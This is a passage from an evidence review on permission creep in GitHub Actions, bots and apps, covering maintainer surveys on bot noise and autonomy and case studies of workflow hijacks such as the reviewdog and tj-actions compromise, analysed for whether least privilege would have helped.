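Creep is more likely when a maintainer adds a permission that doesn't help and leaves it in the file. *Stuck on Red?* found that while a workflow kept failing, 5.7% of new commits changed its file, about twice the usual rate. Some of those edits may have added permissions that didn't help, but others may have been the first part of a correct repair.

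A maintainer can also widen the default in the project's settings, which leaves no commit. The 42% of streaks that ended without any change to the repository could include such cases. Most probably had other explanations, since network problems and outside services were the most common causes in the logs the researchers inspected.

Missing permissions don't seem to cause many workflow failures. *Why Do GitHub Actions Workflows Fail?* (Zheng et al., 2025) examined 375 failed runs from Java projects and attributed 84% to the project's own code, dependencies or configuration. The other 60 failures covered every kind of workflow problem, and missing secrets or permissions were only one kind. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026) studied intermittent failures and listed two authentication failures that were fixed by updating permissions. Two cases are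 too few to estimate a rate, but GitHub runs so many workflows that even a rare cause could lead to many wider grants.

### Apps after installation

A GitHub App normally gains permissions only when the account's owner approves a request from the app's developer. But if the app is allowed to create repositories, GitHub automatically gives it access to each one it creates, without a new approval.

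How often developers request more permissions, and how often owners approve, seems to be unknown. An approval alone wouldn't establish permission creep, because the app may need the permission for a new feature. Excess permissions accumulate if the owner approves the request and the project never uses the feature, or if the project stops using the app and nobody uninstalls it.

Abandoned apps are the best-documented part of the problem. In 2026, the identity-security company Offroad audited 2,890 public listings, 1,295 on GitHub's marketplace and the rest on Google Workspace's. Help Net Security's *OAuth marketplace apps keep access after publishers vanish* reports that 206 apps had publishers with dead web domains. For 89 apps, anyone could buy the publisher's domain. The apps remained listed, and the access users had already granted kept working.

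A buyer of such a domain could send email as the publisher and might use account recovery to take over the app. The buyer would then have the access that customers had given the original publisher, even though the app's permissions would not have changed. On GitHub, 346 of the apps could reach code, and 183 could reach workflows and the machines that run them. Philip Shteyn, Offroad's chief technology officer, says the main cause is that marketplaces check publishers when they approve a listing but do too little afterwards.

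The audit also found 677 apps with at least one permission beyond their stated function. On GitHub, about 60% of the flagged cases were related to the app's purpose but too broad, while the rest seemed unrelated to it. This partly fills the gap in evidence on apps, although a marketplace description is a rough guide to what an app needs.

Offroad describes its audit as mainly a snapshot that didn't measure how long these problems last. It does report that none of the apps flagged to Google and GitHub changed in the two weeks after the companies were told. The published counts of dead and purchasable domains combine the two marketplaces, so they don't give a rate for GitHub. A dead website also doesn't prove that the publisher has gone or that customers no longer need the app.

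Material Security's *The Access You Forgot You Granted* (2026) reports on the use of 22,332 apps connected to Google Workspace at 21 organisations. Nearly half had gone unused for 90 days, and more than a thousand still held working tokens for users who no longer existed. An app unused for 90 days may still have a purpose, since some programs run once a year, but a token for a departed user is harder to justify.

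### A comparison with Android

Researchers have come closer to measuring creep in Android apps. An Android app lists the permissions it may request in one file, and its source code shows which ones it uses, so both *G* and *U* are visible for every version of an open-source app. In *Permission Issues in Open-source Android Apps*, Scoccia, Peruma and colleagues analysed 502,907 commits to 574 apps. They identified the commit that introduced each permission problem and the commit that fixed it, if any.

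About half of the apps had at least one permission problem at some point, and the most common was excess permissions. Developers fixed most problems within a few days, but some lasted for years. These durations include all four kinds of problem in the study, among them requests for too few permissions, which developers have more reason to fix quickly.

The results suggest that unneeded permissions come and go, with a minority lasting a long time. They don't show whether the total grew as the apps aged. They also don't distinguish between a developer adding an unneeded permission and one deleting the code that used it. Scoccia and colleagues cite earlier work by Felt and colleagues, which found Android developers adding unnecessary permissions in futile attempts to make an app work. Maintainers with a failing workflow may well do the same, but their permission system is different and no one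 has checked.

### How strong the evidence is for each route to creep

The evidence is strongest for cases where an app keeps the same permissions after the need for them shrinks, though it is only moderate. A single snapshot can reveal this change over time, because an app that someone authorised and then stopped using is needed less than before. Offroad and Material Security both found access that outlasted its apparent purpose. The main weakness is that the figures on disuse come from Google Workspace, and GitHub projects may behave differently.

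Evidence that existing grants spread to new holders is weaker. Steps that share a job's token are common, but they were counted on only one date, so the counts don't show whether the number of holders grew. The evidence of growth comes from individual cases, such as the reviewdog project, whose list of people with write access grew. The purchasable domains show how a stranger could acquire a grant, but they don't show how often this has happened.

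The evidence is weakest for grants growing beyond what the job needs, which is probably what most people mean by permission creep. Maintainers do add permissions, but researchers haven't compared those additions with what the jobs required. Huang and Lin's results are some evidence against such growth, while the Android research makes it plausible but didn't test it on GitHub. The growth of saved approvals in coding agents is a change in autonomy, so it isn't evidence here. About 2,900 of the workflows in Huang and Lin's data already listed permissions in 2022, and comparing those lists with the 2024 versions would test more directly whether the grants had grown.

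## How maintainers see bots: noise, trust and the wish for autonomy

The history of a workflow file shows when a maintainer changed a bot's permissions, but rarely why. One possible reason is that a maintainer tired of approving a bot's pull requests lets a program merge them automatically, and that program needs write access to the code. Interviews and surveys support parts of this explanation, since many maintainers find bots distracting and some want automatic merging. But no study seems to have followed projects from fatigue through automatic merging to broader permissions, and researchers have asked maintainers almost nothing about bots' permissions, though they have asked a lot about bots' messages.

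### Noise

For *Don't Disturb Me*, Wessel, Wiese and colleagues (2021) interviewed 18 maintainers and three contributors who weren't maintainers about their work with bots on open-source projects. They identified 25 challenges, from finding a suitable bot to paying for its hosting. The most common was noise, raised by 12 of the 21 people, meaning bot activity that gets in the way of people's conversations and work.

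The researchers built a theory of noise from these interviews, starting with its causes. Some bots are noisy by design, such as a coverage bot that comments on every pull request unless someone turns the comments off. Others become noisy through a fault. One maintainer said that when a bot that closes inactive discussions recovers from an outage, it posts all the comments it missed at once. Noise can also arise when maintainers don't foresee what a bot will do in their project, or when developers have nowhere to test a bot except on live projects.

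These causes lead to three kinds of annoying behaviour. Eight interviewees complained about bots that act too often or at the wrong moment, five about long comments, and four about actions nobody had requested. Whether people see such behaviour as noise depends partly on their experience, because a newcomer may welcome a detailed comment that a maintainer has read many times. It also depends on how many bots the project has. One interviewee recalled 30 bots commenting separately in the same place.

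As a result, people got too much information. They missed human comments among those from bots and lost time checking whether notifications came from a person. Some reconfigured or redesigned the bot. Others stopped watching the repository, which ended the notifications for them but not for everyone else.

Ten of the interviewees later reviewed the theory and agreed with it. This is good evidence that the researchers understood them, but not that most maintainers feel the same way. The team recruited partly from people who had posted about bots on Twitter, and from projects with at least three bots, so the interviewees probably had more bots and stronger opinions than most maintainers.

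A larger survey suggests that noise is a serious problem for a minority. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He et al., 2022) studied 1,823 active GitHub projects that used Dependabot or had used it in the past. The median project had received 204 pull requests from the bot. Of the 131 developers who answered a survey, 31% agreed that Dependabot often opened more pull requests than they could handle, and 47% disagreed. Two respondents said this depends on how many libraries a project uses. The survey may understate the problem because it left out projects that gave up on Dependabot before merging ten of its pull requests.

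Bots' comments may also help discussions progress. In the ten Ethereum projects that Vaccargiu and colleagues studied, people expressed more gratitude and optimism, and less confusion, after a bot's comment than before it. The bot may have contributed little to this change, since people often thank each other at the end of a discussion, once someone has solved the problem.

### Merge rates and trust

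Studies of merge rates seem at first to show that maintainers distrust bots.

| Study | Pull requests | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| Mirhosseini and Parnin (2017) | Library updates from Greenkeeper | 32% |
| Wyrich and colleagues | 6.9 million from bots, 2019–2020 | 37% |
| Wyrich and colleagues | 13.8 million from people, 2019–2020 | 73% |
| He and colleagues | About 503,000 routine updates from Dependabot, up to February 2022 | 70% |
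| He and colleagues | About 37,000 security updates from Dependabot, up to February 2022 | 75% |

As He and colleagues recount, Mirhosseini and Parnin found that developers updated their libraries 1.6 times as often with Greenkeeper, an early dependency bot, but merged only about a third of its pull requests. They gave two reasons. The first was update suspicion, in which developers hesitated to merge automated updates after an earlier one had broken their code. The second was notification fatigue, in which developers received so many pull requests that they began to ignore them all.

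In *Bots Don't Mind Waiting, Do They?*, Wyrich, Ghit and colleagues (2021) compared bots with people across 20.6 million pull requests. Maintainers merged bots' pull requests about half as often as people's. When a person did the merging, it took an average of 10.1 hours for a bot's pull request and 14 minutes for a human one. The human average is so short that many people were probably merging their own changes, which makes it an unfair standard for bots.

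The researchers acknowledge another weakness in the comparison. Most of the bots' pull requests updated libraries, while people's covered every kind of change. Dependabot also closes its own pull request when a newer version of the library appears or someone updates it by hand. He et al. looked at ten pull requests that had closed without a merge after some human activity, and Dependabot itself had closed nine of them. An unmerged pull request can therefore mean that the maintainer has already done what the bot proposed.

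He and colleagues also picked only projects that had merged at least ten Dependabot pull requests, which was bound to raise the merge rate. The difference between 32% and 70% in the table therefore doesn't show that trust rose.

There is better evidence that developers respond to information about risk. Dependabot can display a compatibility score, the share of test runs that passed when other projects made the same update. Only 3.4% of pull requests had one. Developers merged 80% of those with a perfect score and 30% of those with a score below 80%. The overall correlation was weak (0.37). Six surveyed developers said Dependabot works well only in projects with good tests of their own.

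A bot can also make maintainers more confident about merging other people's work. In *Quality Gatekeepers*, Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues (2021) studied 1,194 projects for the year before and the year after each adopted a code review bot, usually one that reports test coverage. They fitted a trend to each project's monthly activity and checked whether it changed at adoption. After adoption, projects merged more pull requests, rejected fewer, and needed less discussion. In 12 interviews, maintainers and contributors said the bot's comments made it easier to judge a contribution.

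Some of these projects may have improved their tests at the same time, so the bot might not be the only cause. Merging more pull requests also doesn't prove that the code got better. But a coverage bot only needs to report its results, so these projects could gain this confidence without giving a bot write access to their code.

Sometimes the main obstacle is getting people to review a bot's work, rather than noise or a lack of trust. Wyrich, Hebig and colleagues (2020), in *Perception and Acceptance of an Autonomous Refactoring Bot*, gave a team of 11 students a bot that tidied their code without changing how the code behaved. Over 41 days the bot opened 14 pull requests. The students merged ten and left four open, two of them as reminders of a defect the bot had exposed. They found the bot useful and unobtrusive, but few of them felt responsible for reviewing its pull requests, and the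 bot couldn't press them for a review as a human teammate could.

The students also saw a danger in trusting the bot: after a long run of simple changes, it might propose a riskier one that nobody would review carefully enough.

### How much autonomy developers want

In *Autonomy Is An Acquired Taste*, Ghorbani, Cassee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 open-source developers and then ran a survey experiment with 56 people. They showed each respondent pairs of invented pull request discussions. Two of the pairs differed only in whether the bot proposed a fix unprompted or waited for a developer to ask. Of the 112 responses to these two pairs, 62 favored the bot that waited, 34 favored the bot that acted unprompted, and 16 expressed no preference.

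The 20 respondents who used GitHub most often were split almost evenly, choosing the bot that waited 18 times and the other bot 19 times. The researchers conclude that developers accept more autonomy as they gain experience. The evidence for this is thin. They compared different people at one time, so they can't tell whether anyone's preferences changed. Most respondents were students, only ten could name a bot they had dealt with, and experience with bots made no detectable difference.

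The experiment also tested a mild form of autonomy, in which a bot proposes a fix unprompted but a person still decides whether to merge it. Dependabot already works this way.

The developers whom He and colleagues surveyed knew their bot much better, with a median of 410 interactions. Asked an open question about the features they wanted most, 29 named a way to group several updates into one pull request, 20 named support for more package managers, and 19 named automatic merging, which some would allow only if their tests passed. Since the question didn't suggest any features, 19 is probably a minimum for the number who wanted automatic merging.

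One respondent described automatic merging as "something that basically already happens when I merge such PRs". A maintainer who approves every update without reading it loses very little scrutiny by automating the merge. Another respondent, who merged about 60 updates a day, could not tell whether attackers had published any of them and wanted an authority to check new releases.

GitHub declined to add automatic merging to Dependabot because a malicious release could then spread without any maintainer seeing it. Runzhi He and colleagues think bots should offer automatic merging to projects with thorough tests, and that package hosting sites should vet new releases. The disagreement is partly about who will check updates. A project's tests can catch an update that breaks the code, but they may well pass if the update works normally and also steals passwords.

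Developers seem to have similar reservations about AI tools. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they did and didn't want AI in their work. Three language models sorted the 1,535 answers by how much autonomy each answer allowed AI, and two researchers checked a sample. In 74% of the answers, developers kept AI out of the task, limited it to suggestions, or required their approval before its work took effect, while the other 26% let AI act without approval. Microsoft promotes AI heavily, so developers elsewhere may be more cautious.

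### The path from noise to write access

The explanation based on fatigue has five steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Many pull requests cause fatigue | Interviews, and the 31% of surveyed Dependabot users who had more than they could handle | Reported by developers |
| Fatigue creates demand for automatic merging | 19 developers asked for it | Demand measured, cause inferred |
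| Projects start merging automatically | Outside tools merged 8.17% of Dependabot's pull requests | Use measured, motive inferred |
| The merging program gets write access | GitHub requires it | Technical requirement; growth in grants not measured |
| Some of that access becomes excess | None from these studies | Inferred |

The second step is the most doubtful. Developers may want automatic merging because they trust their tests, even if they receive few pull requests. The researchers could check this with data they already have, by comparing the projects of the 19 developers who asked for automatic merging with those of the other developers. If fatigue explains the requests, the 19 developers' projects should have received more pull requests.

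The nearest measurement comes from Choudhuri and colleagues, who found that developers who considered a task more demanding were somewhat more willing to let AI make decisions without their approval. A one-standard-deviation rise in demand was associated with 20% higher odds, which would raise a 26% chance to about 30%. But the survey measured mental effort, and approving repeated library updates is tedious rather than difficult. Demand also had no clear effect on the overall level of autonomy that developers accepted.

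Bots were already merging pull requests automatically in 2019 and 2020. In Wyrich and colleagues' data from those years, a bot took an average of 12 seconds to merge its own pull request or another bot's. Nobody could have reviewed the change in that time, although tests may have run beforehand.

Merging tools' dependence on write access became obvious when GitHub changed the rules for workflows that Dependabot's pull requests trigger. According to He and colleagues, the change could stop outside merging tools from working on public repositories, and this was the final reason several projects dropped Dependabot. The change was probably GitHub's 2021 decision to give those workflows a read-only token. If so, a restriction on permissions helped drive away users who wanted the bot to have more autonomy.

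Even a project that takes the first four steps may not have permission creep. A dependency bot that pushes its updates to a branch of the repository already has write access to the code, so letting it merge them may require no new permission. If the project adds a separate workflow for merging, that workflow needs the write access it receives. It would have more access than it needs if, for example, the project later stopped merging automatically but left the permission in place. The interviews and surveys don't show how often this happens.

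### Turning the bot down, ignoring it or removing it

Tired maintainers can also change Dependabot's settings. Of the 1,823 projects, 776 (43%) had changed at least one of the settings that He and colleagues tracked, which control how often the bot looks for updates, how many pull requests it may have open, and which libraries it covers. In 336 projects, maintainers made the bot check less often. When maintainers changed the limit on open pull requests more than 90 days after adopting the bot, they lowered it 62.5% of the time. About half of the surveyed developers said they had configured Dependabot to be less noisy.

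Limiting a bot's activity can also stop it from doing anything useful. After an early round of interviews, Wyrich and colleagues limited the students' bot to four open pull requests at a time. It had opened 11 before the change but opened only three in the rest of the trial, because the students left earlier ones open and the bot kept reaching its limit. Most of the students later said the limit had been a mistake.

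Some developers treat pull requests from dependency bots only as reminders. They wait until several libraries are out of date, then update them together by hand. About 28% of Dependabot's pull requests had no visible human activity, but this may overstate the share that developers ignored, because other programs may have merged some of them.

In 206 projects (11.3%), maintainers had removed Dependabot's configuration for reasons other than a restructuring or the end of the project. Only 27 of these projects recorded why. Nine cited notification fatigue, seven the lack of grouped updates, and three the absence of automatic merging, with some giving several reasons. One organisation accounted for 26 of the removals in a single month, so the 206 removals were not all independent decisions.

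Of the 206 projects that removed Dependabot, 141 continued automating updates with another tool, and 122 of those chose Renovate, which can group updates and merge them automatically. Renovate needs its own access to a repository, whereas Dependabot is part of GitHub. Maintainers' fatigue with one bot could therefore lead them to give a new program write access, even if they never turn on automatic merging. He and colleagues didn't report how many projects turned on automatic merging after switching.

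These figures can't show which response is most common, because the researchers counted settings changes and removals per project but automatic merges per pull request.

### Remedies for noise

Grouping updates, the feature developers requested most, cuts the number of pull requests and still leaves a person to approve them. GitHub added it to Dependabot in 2023. But a maintainer who reviews one large pull request instead of ten small ones may look at each update less closely, and if the tests fail, it is harder to tell which update caused the failure.

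In *Guidelines for Developing Bots for GitHub*, Wessel, Zaidman and colleagues (2022) focus on what bots post and when. They advise developers to keep messages short, use a pass or fail mark where a comment isn't necessary, and suggest a specific change when something is wrong. They also recommend letting maintainers set quiet hours, or be notified of a pull request only after its tests pass. The advice draws on the 21 interviews and an earlier survey of 205 contributors and 23 maintainers.

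Their most ambitious proposal is a mediator bot, which combines the output of a project's other bots into one summary. The summary has its own tab on the pull request, so bots no longer interrupt the conversation, and it shows only the latest message from each bot. Newcomers see a version that introduces the information step by step and links to the project's rules.

*Bots for Pull Requests* (2022) used design fiction to develop the mediator. The team told 32 maintainers, contributors, bot developers and researchers an unfinished story about such a bot, asked them to complete it, and used their ideas and worries to shape a prototype. This is a sensible way to find out what people want, but it can't show that the mediator reduces interruptions. To test that, researchers would need to install it in some projects and not in others, then compare how many notifications people receive and how many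 important messages they miss.

Most of these remedies change only what a bot posts, so they require no new permissions. The mediator would be an exception if it had to hide other bots' comments, because it would then need permission to manage comments in every repository where it ran.

### What researchers have asked about permissions

None of these studies reports asking maintainers which permissions their bots held or whether the bots needed them. The 11 statements that He and colleagues asked developers to rate cover usefulness, workload, compatibility scores and configuration. Ghorbani and colleagues asked how people would feel if a bot accepted or rejected their pull request, but their main interview questions don't mention the access the bot would need. Choudhuri and colleagues asked about autonomy but didn't ask about credentials.

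The 25 challenges from the interviews by Wessel and colleagues don't include excess permission either, though a few answers come close. Two people worried about malicious bots, such as one that merges a vulnerability into the code. Two others complained that GitHub doesn't let bots do enough. Five described bots as intrusive because they changed people's work or acted uninvited. One example was Orthographic Pedant, which searched GitHub for spelling mistakes and sent corrections to projects that hadn't asked for them.

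That bot needed no special access to the projects whose maintainers it annoyed, since anyone can propose a change to a public repository from a fork. The amount of noise a bot makes is therefore a poor guide to its permissions, and maintainers may go years without noticing a quiet bot that can rewrite the whole repository.

This may be why excess permission didn't come up. The interviewers asked open-ended questions about the main challenges of bots, so anyone troubled by excess permission could have said so. Its absence is weak evidence that few maintainers had it in mind, but it doesn't show that they knew what their bots could do and were happy with it. Researchers could test what maintainers know by asking them to list each bot's permissions and comparing the lists with the project's settings.

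## How repository bots fail, and when permissions matter

A bot that can rewrite a project's code causes its maintainers no trouble while it works properly. Its permissions matter when it fails, which can happen in three ways. The bot can be a nuisance, following its settings but acting too often or on the wrong things. It can make an error in its job, such as merging a change that breaks the code. Or someone else can hijack it and use its permissions.

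The formula *E* = *G* − *U* helps test whether narrower permissions would have prevented the harm. Let *H* be the set of permissions that the harmful actions used. Least privilege removes *E* and leaves *U*, so it blocks those actions only if *H* contains at least one permission from *E*. If the bot needed everything in *H* for its normal work, no narrower grant could have stopped the harm without also stopping that work. This is true of most nuisances and errors, but often not of hijacks, because a thief can use permissions that the bot itself never used.

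### Too many or badly aimed actions

The nuisance that has been measured best comes from Stale bot, which GitHub introduced in 2017. It labels pull requests and issues that have been inactive for a set number of days, posts a warning, and closes them if nobody responds. Its creators say it helps projects focus on the most important work. Critics say it creates more work than it saves, because contributors resubmit the same work and the discussion gets scattered over several pages.

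Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Helpfulness of Stale Bot for Pull-based Development*, tested these claims on 20 large open-source projects, including Grafana and Home Assistant. They compared the year before each project adopted Stale Bot with the year after, as Wessel and colleagues did in their study of code review bots.

The bot had benefits. Projects closed more pull requests in the first few months as they cleared their backlogs. Pull requests that maintainers eventually merged got a first review sooner, and those that weren't merged were closed sooner. After the first few months, however, projects closed and merged fewer pull requests than before, and the number of active contributors fell considerably.

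The bot stepped in more often on pull requests that were complex, had long reviews, or came from people who had contributed little before. These newcomers most need help from maintainers. Khatoonabadi and colleagues also cite a study of five projects in which maintainers not responding was one of the main reasons people abandoned pull requests. The bot may therefore be closing some newcomers' pull requests because a maintainer never answered them.

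The bot may not have been what drove contributors away. The analysis accounts for existing trends, but not for other changes a project made around the same time. The researchers also picked the 20 projects with the most pull requests, and these varied widely in how much they used the bot. In nine projects it acted on less than a quarter of open pull requests in an average month, and in six on more than half.

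Narrower permissions would not have helped, because Stale bot needs write access to issues and pull requests, and the same access covers labelling, commenting and closing. A maintainer who wants the warnings without the closures has to change the bot's settings. Few seem to do so. An earlier study of 765 projects, which Khatoonabadi and colleagues also cite, found that most kept the bot's initial configuration.

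Dependency bots can also propose unnecessary updates. Research cited by He and colleagues shows that Dependabot opens many pull requests for libraries that a project includes but doesn't need. These pull requests add to maintainers' notification fatigue, but the bot uses the same permissions for pointless updates as for useful ones.

### Work done wrongly

JavaScript projects usually accept a range of versions for each library, so a new release within the range can reach a project without anyone editing a file. Greenkeeper, the early dependency bot, warned maintainers when such a release seemed to break their project. According to He and colleagues, Rombaut and colleagues found that these warnings created a lot of maintenance work, and that many were false alarms caused by problems in the projects' own testing systems.

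The harm here was wasted time, and the bot could cause it just by opening an issue, which anyone with a GitHub account can usually do on a public repository. A better remedy would be for the bot to rerun the tests with the old version of the library. If they still fail, the update probably didn't cause the failure.

Bots can also make the opposite error and let a bad update through. In earlier studies cited by He and colleagues, projects' tests were often unreliable at detecting incompatible updates. The same paper quotes a developer whose team had so often been "bitten by dependency upgrades" that it preferred to wait until just before a release to update. If a bot merges every update that passes the tests, some faulty ones will get in. No study seems to have counted how many, or compared that number with how many get in when people approve updates without reading them.

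The bot needs write access to the code to merge changes. A required review would catch some bad merges, but it would also remove some of the autonomy that the maintainers wanted.

Errors by rule-based bots also tend to stay within *U*. If a labelling bot has no code for deleting files, a bug is unlikely to make it delete any, even if its token allows it to. Excess permission is therefore mostly harmless until someone other than the bot's developer decides how it is used.

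### Flaws that let outsiders steer a bot

An outsider can sometimes use a bot's authority without stealing a credential. Homebrew, which installs software on Macs and Linux computers, had one workflow that approved pull requests if they changed only an application's version number, and another that merged them. In April 2021 a security researcher reported that the approval workflow could misread a pull request and overlook some changed lines. An attacker could have used this flaw to get malicious code merged without anyone seeing it.

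That month, Homebrew publicly disclosed that the researcher had gotten a harmless change merged in a demonstration it had permitted. Maintainers reversed the change and said users didn't need to do anything. They then removed both workflows, took away the bots' ability to commit to the affected repositories, and required a maintainer to approve every pull request.

The flaw was a checking error, but it would have let a stranger decide what the bot merged. Least privilege would not have stopped it, because it exploited permissions the bot needed. Homebrew could narrow the grant only because it also gave up automatic merging, which reduced *U* as well as *G*.

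*Release-Drafter To google/accompanist Compromise* (Khan, 2024) describes a similar weakness in release-drafter, an action that prepares release notes. An outsider could use Dependabot to trigger a workflow in release-drafter's repository and obtain a `GITHUB_TOKEN` with write access to that repository. Other projects, including Google's accompanist, run release-drafter's code in their own workflows, so they were also at risk. A read-only token would have been of little use to the outsider, but release-drafter could have used one only if the workflow didn't need to write anything.

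### The reviewdog and tj-actions compromise

The best-documented hijack became public on 14 March 2025, when `tj-actions/changed-files`, an action that lists the files a pull request changes, began printing the secrets of any job that ran it into the job's log. Anyone can read the logs of a public repository. Gil, Hahami and colleagues, in *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, traced the events back through two other projects to November 2024. The attacker moved from project to project by stealing three personal access tokens, one after another.

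The chain began at SpotBugs, a tool that finds faults in Java programs. On 28 November 2024, a maintainer who was having trouble with an automated workflow in one of its repositories changed it to use the maintainer's own personal access token. The workflow made its secrets available to pull requests from outsiders, and on 6 December the attacker submitted a malicious pull request and stole the token.

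The SpotBugs case is the closest documented match to the invented example of a maintainer who widened a bot's access while looking for a fault. The job may have needed more access than before, but the token could also add people to SpotBugs' main repository, which a job in a different repository hardly needed to do. The workflow's excess permission therefore grew on a known date and for a known reason, which makes this permission creep in the strict sense.

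The attacker used the token three months later, on 11 March 2025, to invite a new account to SpotBugs' main repository. About two minutes later, that account started a workflow that collected all the repository's secrets. One of them was a personal access token belonging to a maintainer of both SpotBugs and reviewdog, a tool that posts the results of code checks on pull requests. Gil and colleagues estimate that this token gave access to both projects.

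With it, the attacker altered `reviewdog/action-setup`, which other reviewdog actions use to install the tool. Workflows usually refer to an action by a version label such as `v1`, and anyone with write access can point that label at different code. From 18:42 to 20:31 UTC that day, workflows using `v1` got the malicious code. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, lists five more reviewdog actions that may have been affected.

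The first suspected cause of the compromise was the way reviewdog gave out write access. Anyone who contributed to one of its actions was automatically invited to join a 118-member team that could write to all of the action repositories, though not to the main reviewdog program. According to the maintainers' account in *reviewdog GitHub Actions are compromised* (Sharma, 2025), the attacker had either taken over a member's account or joined through an invitation.

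On 21 March the security company Wiz reported in *New GitHub Action supply chain attack* (2025) that reviewdog's lead maintainer had identified the account used in the attack with GitHub's help. The attacker had compromised an existing account, which ruled out the second explanation, that the attacker had joined through the automatic invitations to carry out the attack. A smaller team would have given the attacker fewer accounts to target, but the token's owner was an active maintainer who might have kept write access even under a stricter policy. The reviewdog maintainers still ended the automatic invitations and withdrew write access from most contributors.

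Gatsby, a framework for building websites, also gave write access automatically to everyone who contributed. When Gatsby (2020) reconsidered this, its reasons for narrowing people's permissions included mislabelled issues and the noise of more notifications than its core team could manage. It also said that automatic access made it harder to adopt tools for sorting issues.

The attack spread from reviewdog to tj-actions through a workflow in the tj-actions `changed-files` repository. The workflow ran a code-checking action that relied on `reviewdog/action-setup`, in a job that had a personal access token for the project's bot account. The maintainer used this account to look after the repository (Sharma, 2025, *Harden-Runner detection*). Once the attacker had copied the token, they could change the code and move version labels.

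The attacker's first known target was agentkit, a toolkit published by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. On 14 March one of its workflows ran a version of `changed-files` that the attacker had prepared for it. The job's token had write permission for everything in the repository. Coinbase told Gil and colleagues that the attack did no damage, and a maintainer deleted the workflow after a security report.

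Less than two hours later, the attacker pointed most of the version labels of `changed-files` at malicious code. StepSecurity noticed within about an hour, when its monitoring tool recorded a workflow contacting an unexpected address. GitHub took the action offline the next day and restored a clean copy eight hours later. SC Media reports that the tj-actions maintainers revoked the bot's token, adopted least privilege, and decided to stop using personal access tokens in their projects.

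Accounts differ on whether automatic merging played a part. Gil and colleagues say the attacker disguised the malicious change as Renovate's work and added it to a real Renovate pull request, which the repository then merged automatically. Renovate's author, writing partly from memory in a comment on *Tj-actions/changed-files GitHub Action Compromised*, says the attacker only copied the bot's name and didn't need anyone to accept a pull request. In both accounts the attacker already had write access, and the malicious code spread because the version labels were moved to point to it, so turning off automatic merging would probably have made little difference.

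### How many projects leaked secrets

Published figures for the damage range from 218 repositories to nearly 160,000, mainly because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 160,000 | Public repositories three steps removed from `reviewdog/action-setup` through other actions | Gil and colleagues |
| Over 23,000 | Repositories that used `changed-files` | Several sources |
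| 1,104 | Workflow runs during the attack, among about 14,000 repositories searched | GitGuardian |
| 276 | Those runs that showed signs of the attack | GitGuardian |
| 218 | Repositories that leaked secrets | Endor Labs |

More than 23,000 repositories used the action, and the security company Endor Labs found leaked secrets in 218 of them, or about 1%, according to SecurityWeek's *Impact, Root Cause of GitHub Actions Supply Chain Hack Revealed*. Most didn't run the action during the attack, and some had pinned it to an exact version that the attacker couldn't change. SC Media incorrectly reported that all of them had their secrets leaked.

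GitGuardian, another security company, reached a similar result by searching workflow logs. It found 603 exposed secrets, of which 466 (77%) were temporary GitHub tokens. The other 137 included keys for Amazon's cloud service and personal access tokens. When the company tested the secrets, it could confirm that only about 1% still worked. These numbers could be too low, because owners had deleted the logs of 256 runs.

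The temporary tokens did little harm mainly because they expired. The malicious code wrote secrets to the logs instead of sending them to the attacker, who would have had to find and use each token before its job ended. In the mass attack, a token's lifetime probably mattered more than its permissions.

### Which narrower grants would have stopped the attack

Narrower permissions on any one of the three stolen personal access tokens would probably have stopped the attack. If the token in the first SpotBugs workflow had worked only in that repository, the attacker couldn't have used it to add an account to the main repository. No job at SpotBugs needed write access to reviewdog, so a token limited to SpotBugs would have ended the attack there. The code check at tj-actions may have needed to read the code and comment on pull requests, but it had no evident need to replace released versions.

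An attacker who had got that far might have found another route. The December theft also depended on a workflow that made its secrets available to outsiders' pull requests, and a safer trigger would have protected even a token with broad permissions.

The broad reach of these tokens may not have been entirely the maintainers' choice. Classic tokens cannot be limited to chosen repositories. If these were classic tokens, a maintainer who worked on two projects and stored a token in one gave that project's workflows access to the other.

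Limiting the `GITHUB_TOKEN` would not have helped at any of these three points, because its permissions don't restrict other credentials in the same job, as Moazen and colleagues explain. Every study of excess `GITHUB_TOKEN` permissions could therefore have found none in a project that still stored the token that let the attacker into reviewdog.

At Coinbase, by contrast, the `GITHUB_TOKEN` had more access than it needed. The workflow, `changelog.yml`, used `changed-files`, which needs at most read access. Other steps may have needed to write something, but they are unlikely to have needed write access to everything. A narrower token would have reduced what the attacker could attempt while the job was running, but it wouldn't have changed the outcome, because the attack on agentkit failed anyway.

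For most projects that used `changed-files`, the risk depended mainly on which secrets besides the `GITHUB_TOKEN` were in the job. Wiz considered a sensitive leak unlikely if a workflow didn't refer to any secrets of its own. Moving a cloud password out of a job that only lists changed files would have protected the password, whatever permissions the `GITHUB_TOKEN` had.

### Later hijacks and the bias in incident reports

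GitHub describes a pattern of similar attacks over the past year, in which attackers steal secrets, often by first compromising a workflow, and use them to publish malicious packages and break into more projects. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Workflows Attack Affects Hundreds of Repos, Thousands of Secrets* reports that malicious workflows stole thousands of secrets from hundreds of repositories in the GhostAction attack of September 2025. Attackers added at least one of these workflows through a maintainer's compromised account. Narrower permissions for that project's bots wouldn't have kept the attacker out, because the attacker was acting as the maintainer. ThaiCERT's *Megalodon Supply Chain Attack Impacts More Than 5,500 GitHub Repositories* describes an even larger campaign in May 2026.

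In another case from 2026, the permissions of the `GITHUB_TOKEN` did matter. Moazen and colleagues describe malicious JavaScript packages that ran inside a workflow step, took the job's token, and used its write access to save stolen secrets in the victims' own repositories. A read-only token would have prevented the packages from saving the secrets there, but they could still have stolen them and might have sent them somewhere else.

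We can't tell from these cases how often excess permission leads to harm. Nobody writes an incident report about an over-privileged bot that is never attacked, or about a theft that fails because the token could do almost nothing. Many of the investigators work for companies that sell protection against such attacks. Their accounts of the 2025 compromise largely agree on the facts, but they have little reason to publish uneventful cases.

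Some serious hijacks are probably missing as well. Nobody publicly reported the change to reviewdog for more than five days, and the first SpotBugs theft went undiscovered for over three months. Gil and colleagues note that on GitHub's free tier, an organisation's audit log doesn't record changes to version labels.

The table applies the same test to each case. Where researchers didn't record a bot's permissions, the table lists the minimum permissions the bot needed for its actions.

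| Case | Kind of failure | Permission held | Permission needed | Harm | Would a narrower grant have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
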